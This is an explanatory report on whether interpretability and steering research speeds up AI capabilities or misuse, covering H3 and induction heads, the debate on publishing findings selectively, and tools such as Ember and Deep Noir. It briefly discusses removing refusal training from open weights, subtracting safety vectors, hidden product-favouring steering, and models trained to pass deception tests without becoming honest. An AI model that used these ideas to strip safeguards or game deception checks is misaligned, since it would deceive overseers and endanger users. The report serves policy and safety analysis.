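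According to AISI, anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, so the weakening of safety training that Bas and Novak warn about may add little to what an attacker can already do.

Akhtar, Lu, Han, Venhoff, Ng, Raj and their colleagues did not test whether an internal change makes a model better at a dangerous task. Bas and Novak came closest, with vectors for deception and manipulation, but they scored how strongly the text showed the trait, not whether it would deceive anyone. The view that the marginal risk is small is therefore inferred from other kinds of tests.

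A direct test could use the 70 short cyber tasks on which AISI compares open and closed models. Researchers would give one open model the best prompt, tools and fine-tuning that an attacker could manage, then run the tasks with and without the internal change. A gain of two percentage points would be about 1.4 extra tasks, so the researchers would need many repeated runs to distinguish it from chance.

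## Hungry Hungry Hippos: an interpretability finding used to design a new architecture

Interpretability findings can also raise capabilities indirectly, by helping researchers design better models. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) presented a new architecture, H3, designed partly around a finding about attention heads that Anthropic had published earlier that year. Developers have to train an H3 model from scratch, so nobody can use the idea to strengthen a model they have downloaded. The case is therefore weak evidence about training-free methods. It is relevant to capability externalities, specifically whether publishing interpretability research speeds up AI progress in general.

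### Induction heads

The finding concerned induction heads. When a token appears again in a text, an induction head finds its earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. This works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences that were not in the training data.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "sat" holds a record that "cat" came before. When the model reaches the second "cat", the second head, called the induction head, looks up the position with that record and copies "sat" from it.

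Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Across 34 transformers, the heads formed during a short period early in training, and most of the in-context learning appeared in the same period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of the in-context learning.

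For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues called their case preliminary and indirect. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later gave better causal evidence, though only for artificial sequences. It reports that removing all the induction heads reduced two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to chance performance and made a third, with 3 billion, perform much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

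Researchers are still working out why induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified two-layer transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length.

### What state-space models lacked

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every earlier one. A state-space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, the state, and updating it at each token:

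*x*ᵢ = *A* *x*ᵢ₋₁ + *B* *u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *C* *x*ᵢ + *D* *u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the input at token *i*, *x*ᵢ is the state and *y*ᵢ is the output. Training sets the four matrices. For a text of *N* tokens, the computation for attention grows with *N*², while the computation for training a state-space layer grows with *N* log *N*. Going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 multiplies the computation by 100 for attention and by about 13 for the state-space layer.

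In 2022 these models did well on audio and time series but clearly worse than transformers on language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on two artificial tasks, with 5,000 examples per task. In the induction task, a special marker appears in a string of random letters and again at the end, and the model has to give the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a single letter, and has to give the number paired with that letter (2 for "a").

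Attention solved both tasks perfectly, but two existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did not. On the induction task, Gated State Spaces scored 6.8%, where guessing would give 5%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs lacked the ability to remember the token that follows a particular event or to compare tokens from different parts of the text.

An H3 layer supplies both by combining two state-space models with multiplication:

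output = *Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformed copies of the input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. In the recall example, the shift model delays its input by one token, so when the layer reads "2", it still has a signal that the previous token was "a". The first multiplication uses this signal to pass the 2 to the diagonal model, which can hold it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication outputs the 2. The delay works roughly like the first head in the transformer's pair, and the second multiplication does the matching.

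### The scores on real text

Fu and colleagues then trained 12-layer models of about 125 million weights on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
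| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.8 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, trailing it by 0.4 points, compared with 3.4 for Gated State Spaces. This is decent evidence that the tasks measure something that matters for language, although they don't perfectly predict how models rank on real text. S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both tasks but worse on real text.

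H3 drew the most notice as a rival to transformers when its hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.6, a full point better than the transformer (lower is better). But very little of that improvement seems to come from the induction-inspired design. Gated State Spaces failed the induction task, yet it reached 19.8 with the same two attention layers. Once a model has attention layers for recall, using H3 layers instead of the older Gated State Spaces layers improves perplexity by only about 0.2 points.

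The larger models in the paper, with up to 2.7 billion weights, are mostly hybrids too. At that size, the hybrid reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion weights generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. Without attention layers, the 125-million-weight H3 averaged only 40.4% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 53.9% for the hybrid and 50.8% for GPT-Neo. Training at these sizes also depended on FlashConv, which speeds up the computation on graphics chips and did not come from interpretability research.

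A year later, a group including two of the H3 paper's authors found that the tasks had been too easy. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models and gave the transformers a stronger, more modern design. At the smaller size, H3's perplexity was now about a point worse than the transformer's (12.06 against 11.01), even though H3 had more weights. Most of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that complete a pair of words seen earlier in the same passage but rare in training. On these tokens, H3's perplexity was 6.75 and the transformer's was 2.16, while on all the others the two were almost equal.

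H3 scored 99.8% on a synthetic recall test but was still bad at recall in real text. The test required one recall per text, at a fixed position, from a handful of possible tokens, whereas real text requires many recalls, at varying distances and from a large vocabulary. In hindsight, Olsson and colleagues' finding looks sounder than the tests, because the ability they had singled out accounted for most of what the newer architectures lacked.

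### A warning about publishing, and its forecast

In 2023 the case entered a debate among AI safety researchers. Until then the worry that interpretability research would advance capabilities had been mostly theoretical, and H3 looked like a real example. People who took it as a warning didn't claim that it was an important advance. They expected it to do little to bring forward powerful AI, and thought it unlikely that this type of architecture would become the state of the art. What concerned them was that the mechanism worked at all: someone explained part of a transformer, and someone else used the explanation to build a competitor. If a modest finding could do that, a deeper one might do much more. They also thought that interpretability was probably crucial for making AI safe and that secrecy would slow it down, so the example left them uncertain about what to publish, which is the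 subject of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*

Even if capability work is easier than safety work and has more people doing it, this doesn't quite support the stronger worry that any general insight into how models compute will help capabilities more. If there are already many ways to improve a model, one more may add little, while a single workable idea could make a large difference to a safety problem that nobody knows how to solve.

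The forecast about the state of the art has held up only partly. H3 did not replace the transformer, but its successors went further. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) kept H3's overall structure, changed one component, and used a larger set of small tests to guide the design. Hyena's recall scores correlated with its performance on real text, which suggested that designers might be able to predict how a large model would perform from low-compute experiments on models with one or two layers.

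*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) combined H3's design with the transformer's feed-forward network in a single block. In H3, the matrices that update the state are the same for every token, so the model can't select what to keep based on what it reads. Mamba's more basic change was to compute some of these matrices from the current token, which lets it store a name and ignore filler. Gu and Dao motivated this change with two artificial tasks. Mamba could solve one of them, the induction task, on texts of more than a million tokens. The paper reports that a Mamba model with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size.

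H3 has influenced recent open models mainly through Mamba. IBM's Granite 4.0 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, both from 2025, include models that combine a few attention layers with many layers of Mamba-2, a revised Mamba, so part of their design goes back to H3. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has a less direct connection, because it mixes attention with a form of linear attention, an approximation that needs less compute and is older than H3. Fu and colleagues credit earlier work on Gated State Spaces with showing that mixing attention and state space layers helps.

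*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* lists GPT, Gemini and Claude as standard transformers, so the forecast seems to have been right for them. However, the companies publish too little about their architectures for outsiders to be sure.

### Whether the designers needed the finding

Withholding the Anthropic paper would have achieved nothing if the H3 team would have found the same tests without it. But Fu and colleagues call their tasks "inspired by" the paper, and write that this kind of work informed both the design of H3 and the choice of tasks.

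But associative recall predates H3. Fu and colleagues take it from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others about a different kind of network, and Arora and colleagues trace the task to 2014 and the underlying idea to work on memory from 1969. The other task in *Mamba* is a variation on a copying test from 2016. H3's formula also borrows much of its structure from linear attention. A researcher in 2022 investigating why state-space models were bad at language could have found all of these in the ordinary machine-learning literature.

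The interpretability paper gave researchers a reason to focus on recall rather than on a weak language model's other possible faults. That was probably useful, but there was another way to identify the problem. Arora and colleagues sorted the tokens of real text by whether their word pair had appeared before, then compared the models' errors on each group, which requires no knowledge of attention heads. They already knew that recall was a good place to look, so their work doesn't prove that someone would have found the problem unaided. But the gap between the models was large and concentrated in one kind of token, and several groups were trying to close it. The finding most likely brought H3 forward by some months rather than making it possible.

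### The wider track record

One side of the 2023 debate found the record reassuring. On this view, interpretability had produced almost no capability gains, and nobody could name a state-of-the-art model that owed its accuracy to it. Papers sometimes credited earlier interpretability work, but the improvements disappeared when developers trained larger models. Sceptics connect this with Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs built on human insight.

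Potts (2025) takes a very different view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, including H3, and that the field's long study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". To answer the bitter lesson, he cites a problem that more computing power alone wouldn't have fixed, in how transformers represent word order. Researchers studied the early method, saw why it failed on long texts, and replaced it with ones that helped make today's very long inputs possible.

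Much of this disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis based on intuition and trial and error, which would cover almost every improvement to the transformer. The sceptics count only research that explains a model's internal parts, and they require the result to appear in the best models of the day. H3 is one of the better examples by that standard, though a modest one. The narrower definition is more useful for decisions about publishing, because nobody proposes to keep all analysis of neural networks secret. But requiring an effect on the most accurate models is too strict. H3's main attraction was speed on long texts, and a model that is cheaper to run can also accelerate AI progress.

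Potts writes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer yet, and that safety gains so far have come mostly from testing models' behaviour and adjusting their training. If he is right about both safety and capabilities, interpretability has so far benefited capabilities more than safety, which supports the case for caution more than he intends.

### Interpretability in training

More recent work applies interpretability to training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labeled. Training on this data makes a model more likely to write the preferred kind of answer, but it can also teach habits that happen to be common in those answers, such as flattery or heavy formatting. Bhalla and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to list the concepts that separate preferred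 from rejected answers before training, so that a developer can decide which ones the model should learn.

One of their four ways to block an unwanted concept is to subtract it from the reward:

*r*′ = *r* − *λ* × *s*

where *r* is the original reward, *s* measures how strongly the answer shows the concept and *λ* sets the size of the correction. Suppose that a plain, correct answer earns 1.0 and a cheerful but less useful one earns 1.2. If the cheerful answer scores 0.8 for cheerfulness, the plain one scores 0, and *λ* is 0.5, the cheerful answer's reward falls to 0.8 and training now favours the plain one. The other three methods steer the model's activations during training, add a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait so that the model attributes it to the prompt, or remove the data that teaches it.

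To test these methods, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. The model picked up each trait, and the four methods substantially reduced it, though removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread across a whole answer. Because the researchers planted the traits themselves, this test shows only that the methods can remove a known problem. The methods also found a previously unknown problem in real data. Training on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, made it easier for users to jailbreak a model, or get around its refusals.

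Reversing the correction strengthens a concept, and Bhalla and colleagues used this to improve a model's safeguards and make it more playful. These changes affected the model's behaviour rather than its ability, but the researchers expect their arguments to apply to training for reasoning as well. If a developer could identify and reward the features of good reasoning in the same way, interpretability would contribute to capabilities much more directly than it did with H3.

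## The proposal to publish interpretability findings selectively

A finding about a model's internals may help some people make models safer and others make them more capable, so researchers have to decide whom to tell. In April 2023 two AI safety researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, proposed differential publishing. Researchers would weigh how much each finding helps safety against how much it helps capability. They would show findings with high capability potential to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publish the rest widely. According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one reason for the proposal was worry about H3, the architecture partly inspired by induction heads.

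### The case for publishing and the risks

Hobbhahn and Chan think publishing is good unless it advances capabilities more than safety. Making AI safe probably requires many people to build on one another's work, which they can't do if they can't read it. Newcomers rarely see documents that circulate privately, and they need publications of their own to get jobs and grants. Open work also attracts academics to the field, and researchers take more care over results they expect strangers to check.

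The proposal describes three ways a finding could raise capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it perform better, though Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case of this. A finding might give someone else the idea for an improvement, as induction heads did for H3. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary development, because a developer who can check whether a model has learned a particular concept can correct the training and try again sooner.

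Hobbhahn and Chan were only somewhat reassured that interpretability had produced few capability gains. They thought a finding's usefulness for capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for safety, because both depend on how well people understand the model. If so, interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it wasn't yet good enough to be very useful for anything.

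They also expected a few findings to account for most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. Nobody can take a finding back once it is online.

Apart from capability risks, Hobbhahn and Chan worry that if researchers publish a good test for deception, developers might train models against it, and the models could learn to pass the test without becoming honest. They therefore suggest keeping some tests in reserve.

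### From a private document to a conference

The proposal ranks ways of publishing from the smallest audience to the largest: a private document sent to a small circle, a post on a forum where many readers care about AI safety, an online preprint, and a submission to a major conference. As the audience grows, a smaller share of it cares about safety. Social media can upset this order, because a forum post that spreads widely may reach more academics than a conference paper.

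The argument for sharing findings with a small circle first is that most of a project's direct benefit to safety comes from relatively few people who work on similar problems. Hobbhahn and Chan think the riskiest findings are basic insights into how networks work, since these could change how developers design or train models. They see less risk in probes, which are small classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations, and very little in further examples of something already known. They advise researchers who are unsure to ask someone more senior.

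### Closing the research, choosing it differently, or publishing it

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares argues that interpretability research will eventually have to become private. He expects that interpretability research good enough to make AI safe would first uncover serious capability improvements. In 2023 he thought the field was still far from that point and that secrecy would slow its growth, so he advised keeping research private only when it could significantly advance the most capable models. Researchers would share those results within a network of people from several organisations who had promised not to use them for that purpose. He thinks it is much more important to stop publishing research that aims directly at capabilities.

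This plan depends on researchers recognising a dangerous finding before they publish it, although its uses may become clear only years later. It also requires someone to build a network. In the 2023 debate, one supporter of greater secrecy admitted to having no better idea than keeping results inside a single research group. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* warned that if only worried researchers hold back, the fastest progress may come from teams that expect safety to follow automatically from capability.

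Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, gives a reason to expect dangerous findings. He thinks making AI safe probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Developers found today's architectures mostly by guesswork, so he doubts they are close to the best possible. People with that level of understanding could probably build much better ones. He wants researchers to set up confidentiality agreements and vetting before they need them.

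But safety might require much less understanding than this. A probe that reliably detected deception would be valuable even if nobody could explain the rest of the model. Bushnaq's argument is strongest if such partial methods prove unreliable, because researchers would then have to aim for deeper understanding.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, thinks the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish. If publishing a result would do harm, he thinks the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wants the field to value understanding, and would be sad if status came from making models score higher. He thinks researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone improve capabilities without adding to understanding, but he considers indirect effects too hard to predict and worrying about them paralysing. He thinks newcomers worry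 far too much, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a capability advance.

Researchers choosing a project carefully have to make the same forecast as when deciding whether to publish, but with less information. Nanda accepts that this forecast can be hard to make. Potts, however, urges interpretability researchers to look for methods that offer "a clear path from analysis to improvement", which would make improving models one of the field's main aims.

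Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, also puts the choice of work first, arguing that work too risky to publish is often better not done because it could be misused or imitated even if it stays unpublished. He thinks anyone who does such work should have no financial interest in the result. However, he doesn't think interpretability deserves special suspicion, since many methods that make networks easier to understand also make them perform worse. The weakness of his rule is that a risk may appear only after the experiment, when it is too late to choose another project. For example, someone studying how a model refuses requests might accidentally discover how to make it reason better.

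A contributor identified only as Richard favours publishing almost everything. He ranks this danger so far below others that he suspects people object on principle, not because they expect much harm. Others who favour openness point out that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so publishing should speed up interpretability proportionally more. This is a good argument about typical findings but is less convincing about a rare, very important one, which might help thousands of capabilities researchers at once.

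Another comment on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* objects that secrecy could hold back tools. It compares interpretability with cars and programming libraries, which became good through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. A small group could keep one great insight private without losing much, but if progress depends on software that every developer uses, secrecy would prevent that software from becoming good. The commenter accepts that open tools would probably speed up capabilities, but would prefer a world where capabilities arrive six months earlier and developers can easily examine their models. This is a strong case for sharing tools, but it doesn't show that researchers should share every result they obtain with them.

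### If both kinds of usefulness grow together

Hobbhahn and Chan's claim of proportionality creates a problem for their own rule. Let *s* be the safety benefit of publishing a finding, *c* the capability it adds, and *h* the harm from each unit of capability. Publishing is worthwhile if

*s* − *h* × *c* > 0

If capability is always proportional to safety benefit, so that *c* = *k* × *s*, this becomes

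*s* × (1 − *h* × *k*) > 0

Whether the left side is positive now depends only on *h* and *k*, which are the same for every finding. A bigger finding makes the decision matter more but doesn't change it, so researchers who follow the rule would publish either everything or nothing.

The size of a finding would matter if harm grew faster than capability. Suppose that each finding adds half as much capability as safety, and that the harm equals the square of the added capability. A small finding with a safety benefit of 1 would add 0.5 of capability and cause 0.25 of harm, for a net gain of 0.75. A large one with a benefit of 10 would add 5 of capability and cause 25 of harm, for a net loss of 15. Researchers should then publish small findings and withhold large ones, which is close to what Soares recommends. They would need to judge a finding's size, but not its ratio of safety to capability.

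Whether a finding is worth sharing can also depend on who receives it. Suppose that sharing the large finding with a trusted circle would provide 7 of its 10 units of safety benefit but only 0.5 of its 5 units of capability. Publishing it to everyone would then add the remaining 3 units of safety but 4.5 of capability. This is the better argument for Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal, because private sharing can have a good ratio of safety to capability even if the finding as a whole doesn't. But if usefulness for safety and usefulness for capability always rise together, the argument applies equally to every finding, so it still doesn't identify which ones to hold back. It also assumes that a small circle can get most of the benefit, which is false if the objection about tools is correct.

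The two kinds of usefulness probably don't rise together as closely as the proposal suggests. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves make an exception for probes, which they call less risky than basic insights. Casper's examples of methods that make networks easier to understand but less capable are also exceptions. The link may get stronger, though. A third comment on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* notes that trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, so developers may turn to interpretability for ideas they once got by experimenting.

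For training-free changes, it often matters more whether other people would get the same gain without the finding. Ng, like Han and colleagues, found what to change by testing the options, so withholding an explanation would have hindered safety researchers somewhat while preventing almost no misuse.

### A list of heads that improve chemistry

Suppose a researcher finds that amplifying 40 attention heads in an open-weight model raises its score on a university chemistry test from 60% to 63%. Should the researcher publish the list of heads?

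Under Hobbhahn and Chan's rule, how the list of heads should be published depends on how the researcher describes it. Described as one more example of heads with a particular role, the list would carry very low risk. Described as a way to raise chemistry scores, it has obvious capability uses and little value for safety, so the researcher should show it to a few trusted people first. The second description seems more accurate, because anyone with the weights could use the list as soon as it was published.

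Soares's condition for secrecy isn't met, since three extra points in one subject wouldn't advance the most capable models. He would have more reason to worry about a method that worked on every subject and every model. Bushnaq's argument also gives little reason to withhold the list of heads, because it doesn't explain why they help. A full explanation would be closer to the kind of understanding he expects to improve models greatly.

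Nanda would probably have advised a different project, because the list would help someone raise a score without teaching them much about the model. Casper's advice would also apply before the experiment, when the researcher could have tested the method on geography instead. Richard would presumably publish the list.

The argument about tools supports releasing the code used to find the heads, even if the researcher keeps the list of heads private. But releasing the code would largely defeat the purpose of withholding the list. If the search were as quick as Han and colleagues' was, anyone with the code and a set of chemistry questions could soon recreate the list.

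These positions mostly concern the speed of AI progress in general. The chemistry list raises a different worry, that one person could use it to make a public model more helpful for an attack. The relevant measure here is the marginal risk, not the ratio of safety to capability, and for a gain of three points that risk is probably very small. Even so, the researcher could demonstrate the method on a harmless subject and leave out the chemistry list. The paper would lose almost nothing, though the precaution would work only until someone repeated the search.

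### What researchers have published since

People on different sides of the 2023 debate have since published together. Bushnaq, Nanda and Casper all contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review that appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in an open journal that September. The other contributors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the independent group Apollo Research, so all three organisations were willing to let their staff discuss the field's unsolved problems publicly.

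Researchers also publish work that is more directly useful for raising capabilities. Nanda, whom Sharkey and colleagues list under Google DeepMind, contributed to the hybrid experiments with base and thinking models. These experiments partly fit the norm he proposed in 2023, because they examine what further training teaches a model, but a capabilities researcher could also learn from them.

Outsiders can't tell from a laboratory's publications how it decides what to withhold, because they don't see the withheld results. Motives are also disputed. In 2023 some participants suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team felt pressure to produce work that would help the company's models. Others thought the team chose its own research directions, and that hiring and company culture had more influence than orders from above. If either kind of influence is strong, a company might share findings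 that help safety but keep those that would help its competitors. From outside, this would look like differential publishing, even though the reason was commercial.

### Dual-use statements

Two large machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, now ask researchers to consider how their work could affect society. In 2026, ICML lets authors add an impact statement beyond the eight pages allowed for a paper. It appears to require the statement for ordinary papers, since it exempts position papers. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist that covers societal impact, and it rejects papers without the checklist before review.

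Conference ethics rules seldom decide whether a paper appears. NeurIPS (2026) expects its ordinary reviewers to consider the conference's code of ethics, but a separate ethics review happens mainly when they raise a concern, and the ordinary reviews alone determine acceptance. The process also comes too late for differential publishing, since a paper under review has usually been shared with a small circle of readers already and may be online as a preprint.

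Recent papers on steering discuss misuse, mostly as a matter of unwanted behaviour. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes the simplest version of the problem, which is that if adding a vector makes a model safer, subtracting it may make the model less safe. The paper recommends safeguards that check the model's output. These can protect users of a company's service, but they offer little protection against people who run an open-weight model themselves and can leave the checks out.

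*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also warns that people could use steering to strengthen harmful behaviour, and that steering may accidentally change other capabilities. Raj adds that being able to control a model doesn't make the control beneficial. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) raises a less familiar danger, which is that users may find it hard to notice steering. A company could, for instance, run a model with a hidden vector that makes it favour certain products. The user is then the victim, and being unable to change the model's internals does not protect them.

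*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes its experiments as controlled diagnostics rather than instructions for deployment. This description clarifies how to interpret the results, but it doesn't limit what readers can do with the method.

Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, call steering "inherently dual-use" and publish all their code. Their experiments suggest why statements about dual use focus on behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, the better of their two methods cut the share of toxic continuations, as judged by another language model, from 34.4% to 1.8%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 55.0% to 52.0%. Their other method cut Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU accuracy from 56.2% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who reversed these methods might get a more abusive model, but the results give no reason to expect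 a more capable one.

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the clearest statement about capability, though its method isn't training-free because it uses vectors to help train a model. The paper acknowledges that people could apply any improvement in reasoning to harmful tasks. It argues that the method adds no new direct means of misuse beyond what the public base models already allow, and that its vectors represent correct answers rather than refusal.

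The comparison with the base models is incomplete, because if the method works, the trained model reasons better than the public one. A fairer comparison would be with the same model after ordinary training, since an attacker could already train it that way. The point about refusal is reasonable but needs testing because, as Raj's mathematics results suggest, what a vector represents doesn't reliably show what else it will affect.

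## Releasing interpretability tools: open libraries, hosted services and automation

Changing a model's internals requires access to its activations, hardware that can run the model, a way to find what to change, and the skill to combine these. Released software provides much of this, though no single release provides everything.

### Libraries and ready-made parts

TransformerLens, an open library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, supplies hooks for reading and changing activations. Akhtar and colleagues used it to multiply neuron outputs in GPT-2. A good programmer could write the same hooks without it, but would first have to learn how each model's code is organised. Users of the library still have to work out which neurons to amplify.

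Other releases help with that choice. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing code helps researchers work out which internal features led to an output, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 offers trained sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, released open autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B in January 2025. With these autoencoders, users don't have to train their own, but they still have to find out which features improve the answers, since a feature that is active during algebra may only mark the topic.

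Users also have to download the model and run it themselves. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, several times what a gaming graphics card can hold. Compressing each weight to half a byte cuts this to 35 gigabytes. Nothing else stops someone who has the hardware, because the maker of an open tool can't monitor its use or take back copies people have downloaded.

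### Ember, a hosted service

Goodfire's Ember, which launched in December 2024, let customers turn features up or down in the same two Llama models over the internet. The models ran on Goodfire's servers, so customers didn't need the weights or the hardware to run them. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, they needed only an access key and a few lines of code. Goodfire acknowledged that finding the right features and strengths in a 70-billion-weight model is hard, so Ember had a mode called Auto Steer that suggested both from a short prompt.

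The launch examples were mostly about controlling behaviour. In one, Ember detected an attempted jailbreak and turned up the model's refusal feature. In another, a simple classifier used three features, including one for "business expansion", to predict the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. Neither example shows that steering made Llama better at a difficult task.

Goodfire said it had removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and that it monitored and filtered customers' inputs and the models' outputs. Safety researchers could request access to the removed features to study them.

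Removing features by subject is a reasonable defence against someone who wants to make a model abusive, but a weak one against someone who wants to make it more capable. Goodfire gives "technical explanation" as an example of a feature. If turning it up improved answers about chemistry, it would also improve answers to dangerous chemistry questions, even though the feature looks harmless. Only the filters on inputs and outputs could catch that use, and they work only within the service.

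According to AI Engineer, which organises conferences for AI developers, Goodfire shut down Ember's demonstration interface and API (the connection that customers' programs used) in February 2026. The company could not withdraw the autoencoders that people had already downloaded.

Steering in Ember's demonstration was hard to tune, because too little did nothing and too much produced gibberish. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, has since offered an explanation in *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview from The Cognitive Revolution. He says that models arrange some concepts along curves, with the days of the week forming a circle. A straight vector from Monday to Friday cuts across the circle, through points that don't correspond to any day. Goodfire finds that following the curve works far better. This might make future tools more effective, but his example is control over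 the shape of a designed protein, not a higher test score.

### A demonstration that needs no code

The web page that Akhtar and colleagues host requires the least from its users. It runs GPT-2 Small, Medium, Large and XL and Pythia-160M. A visitor can measure the model's confidence in an answer, see a prediction of whether amplification will help, and apply the amplification. Akhtar and colleagues describe the page as a research demonstration, not a production system.

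The predictions are probably less reliable for four of the five models, because the confidence thresholds come from GPT-2 Medium and Akhtar and colleagues warn that every other model needs its own. The best layer for arithmetic was also different: layer 8 in GPT-2 Medium but layer 0 in Pythia-160M. The page poses almost no direct risk because its models are so weak, but someone could build a similar one for a stronger open model.

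| Release | What it supplies | What the user still needs | What the maker can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Hooks | Weights, hardware, targets, programming | Nothing about existing copies |
| Open autoencoders for Llama | A list of candidate features | Weights, hardware, testing, programming | Nothing about existing copies |
| Ember (2024 to 2026) | Model, hardware, suggested features | A few lines of code | Filter, monitor, withdraw |
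| Neuron-amplification page | Model, hardware, targets | A web browser | Change or withdraw the page |

### Automating the search

Finding what to change, and how strongly, usually takes the most work. *Deep Noir* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026), from a US Navy research centre, automates this for models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Its main test is whether a model can tell spam from legitimate email. The user supplies the model, the two answer words and 50 labelled examples.

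The program begins with the logit lens, which takes the running sum at an early layer and converts it into word scores as if that layer were the last. This shows how strongly the model already favours one answer at that point. The program uses the result, with a score for the attention heads, to rank the layers. It then picks one, two or four heads whose outputs have the most influence on the right answer, and computes a direction *d* from the two classes' average activations. The steering vector is

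*v* = 450 × *M* × *d* ⊙ *m*

where *M* sets the strength and *m* is a list of ones and zeros that confines the change to part of the running sum. Finally, the program tries values of *M* between 0.01 and 20 and keeps the most accurate setting. It can then repeat the process on the remaining errors, and it undoes any step that lowers accuracy. A search takes between 4 and 31 minutes for the smallest models and about half an hour for those with 7 billion weights, on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

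The gains on spam are very large, but the same models gain little on judging whether film reviews are positive:

| Task | Model | Unmodified | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Gemma-2-9B | 52.0% | 94.4% |
| Spam | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 82.8% |
| Film reviews | Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| Film reviews | Llama-3.1-8B | 92.0% | 94.0% |

Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the unmodified models were close to chance on spam, probably because they gave nearly every email the same label. Suppose a model's score for "spam" exceeds its score for "ham" by 3.0 and 2.5 on two spam emails, and by 1.5 and 1.0 on two legitimate ones. It labels all four as spam and gets half of them right, although it ranks both spam emails above both legitimate ones. Subtracting 2 from every difference would make all four labels correct. A steering vector that shifts the model towards "ham" by a similar amount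 on every email could do the same.

One of the robustness tests supports this explanation. Steering gained 4 points when 80% of the examples were spam and 47 points when 80% were legitimate. A model that labeled almost everything spam would show this pattern, since it would already be right about most of the first set and wrong about most of the second. If the model was doing this, a user could get much of the gain by adjusting the two word scores instead of the activations. The main comparisons in *Deep Noir* don't rule this out.

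The gains also shrink on new examples. A setting for Llama-3.2-1B gained 20 points or more on the part of an email collection used in the search, but 8 points on another part. On the full set of 872 film reviews, accuracy rose by 7.3 points, from 76.9% to 84.3%, which is still useful for a model of that size. Settings don't always carry over between email collections, and one that gained 30 points on its own collection lost 28 on another.

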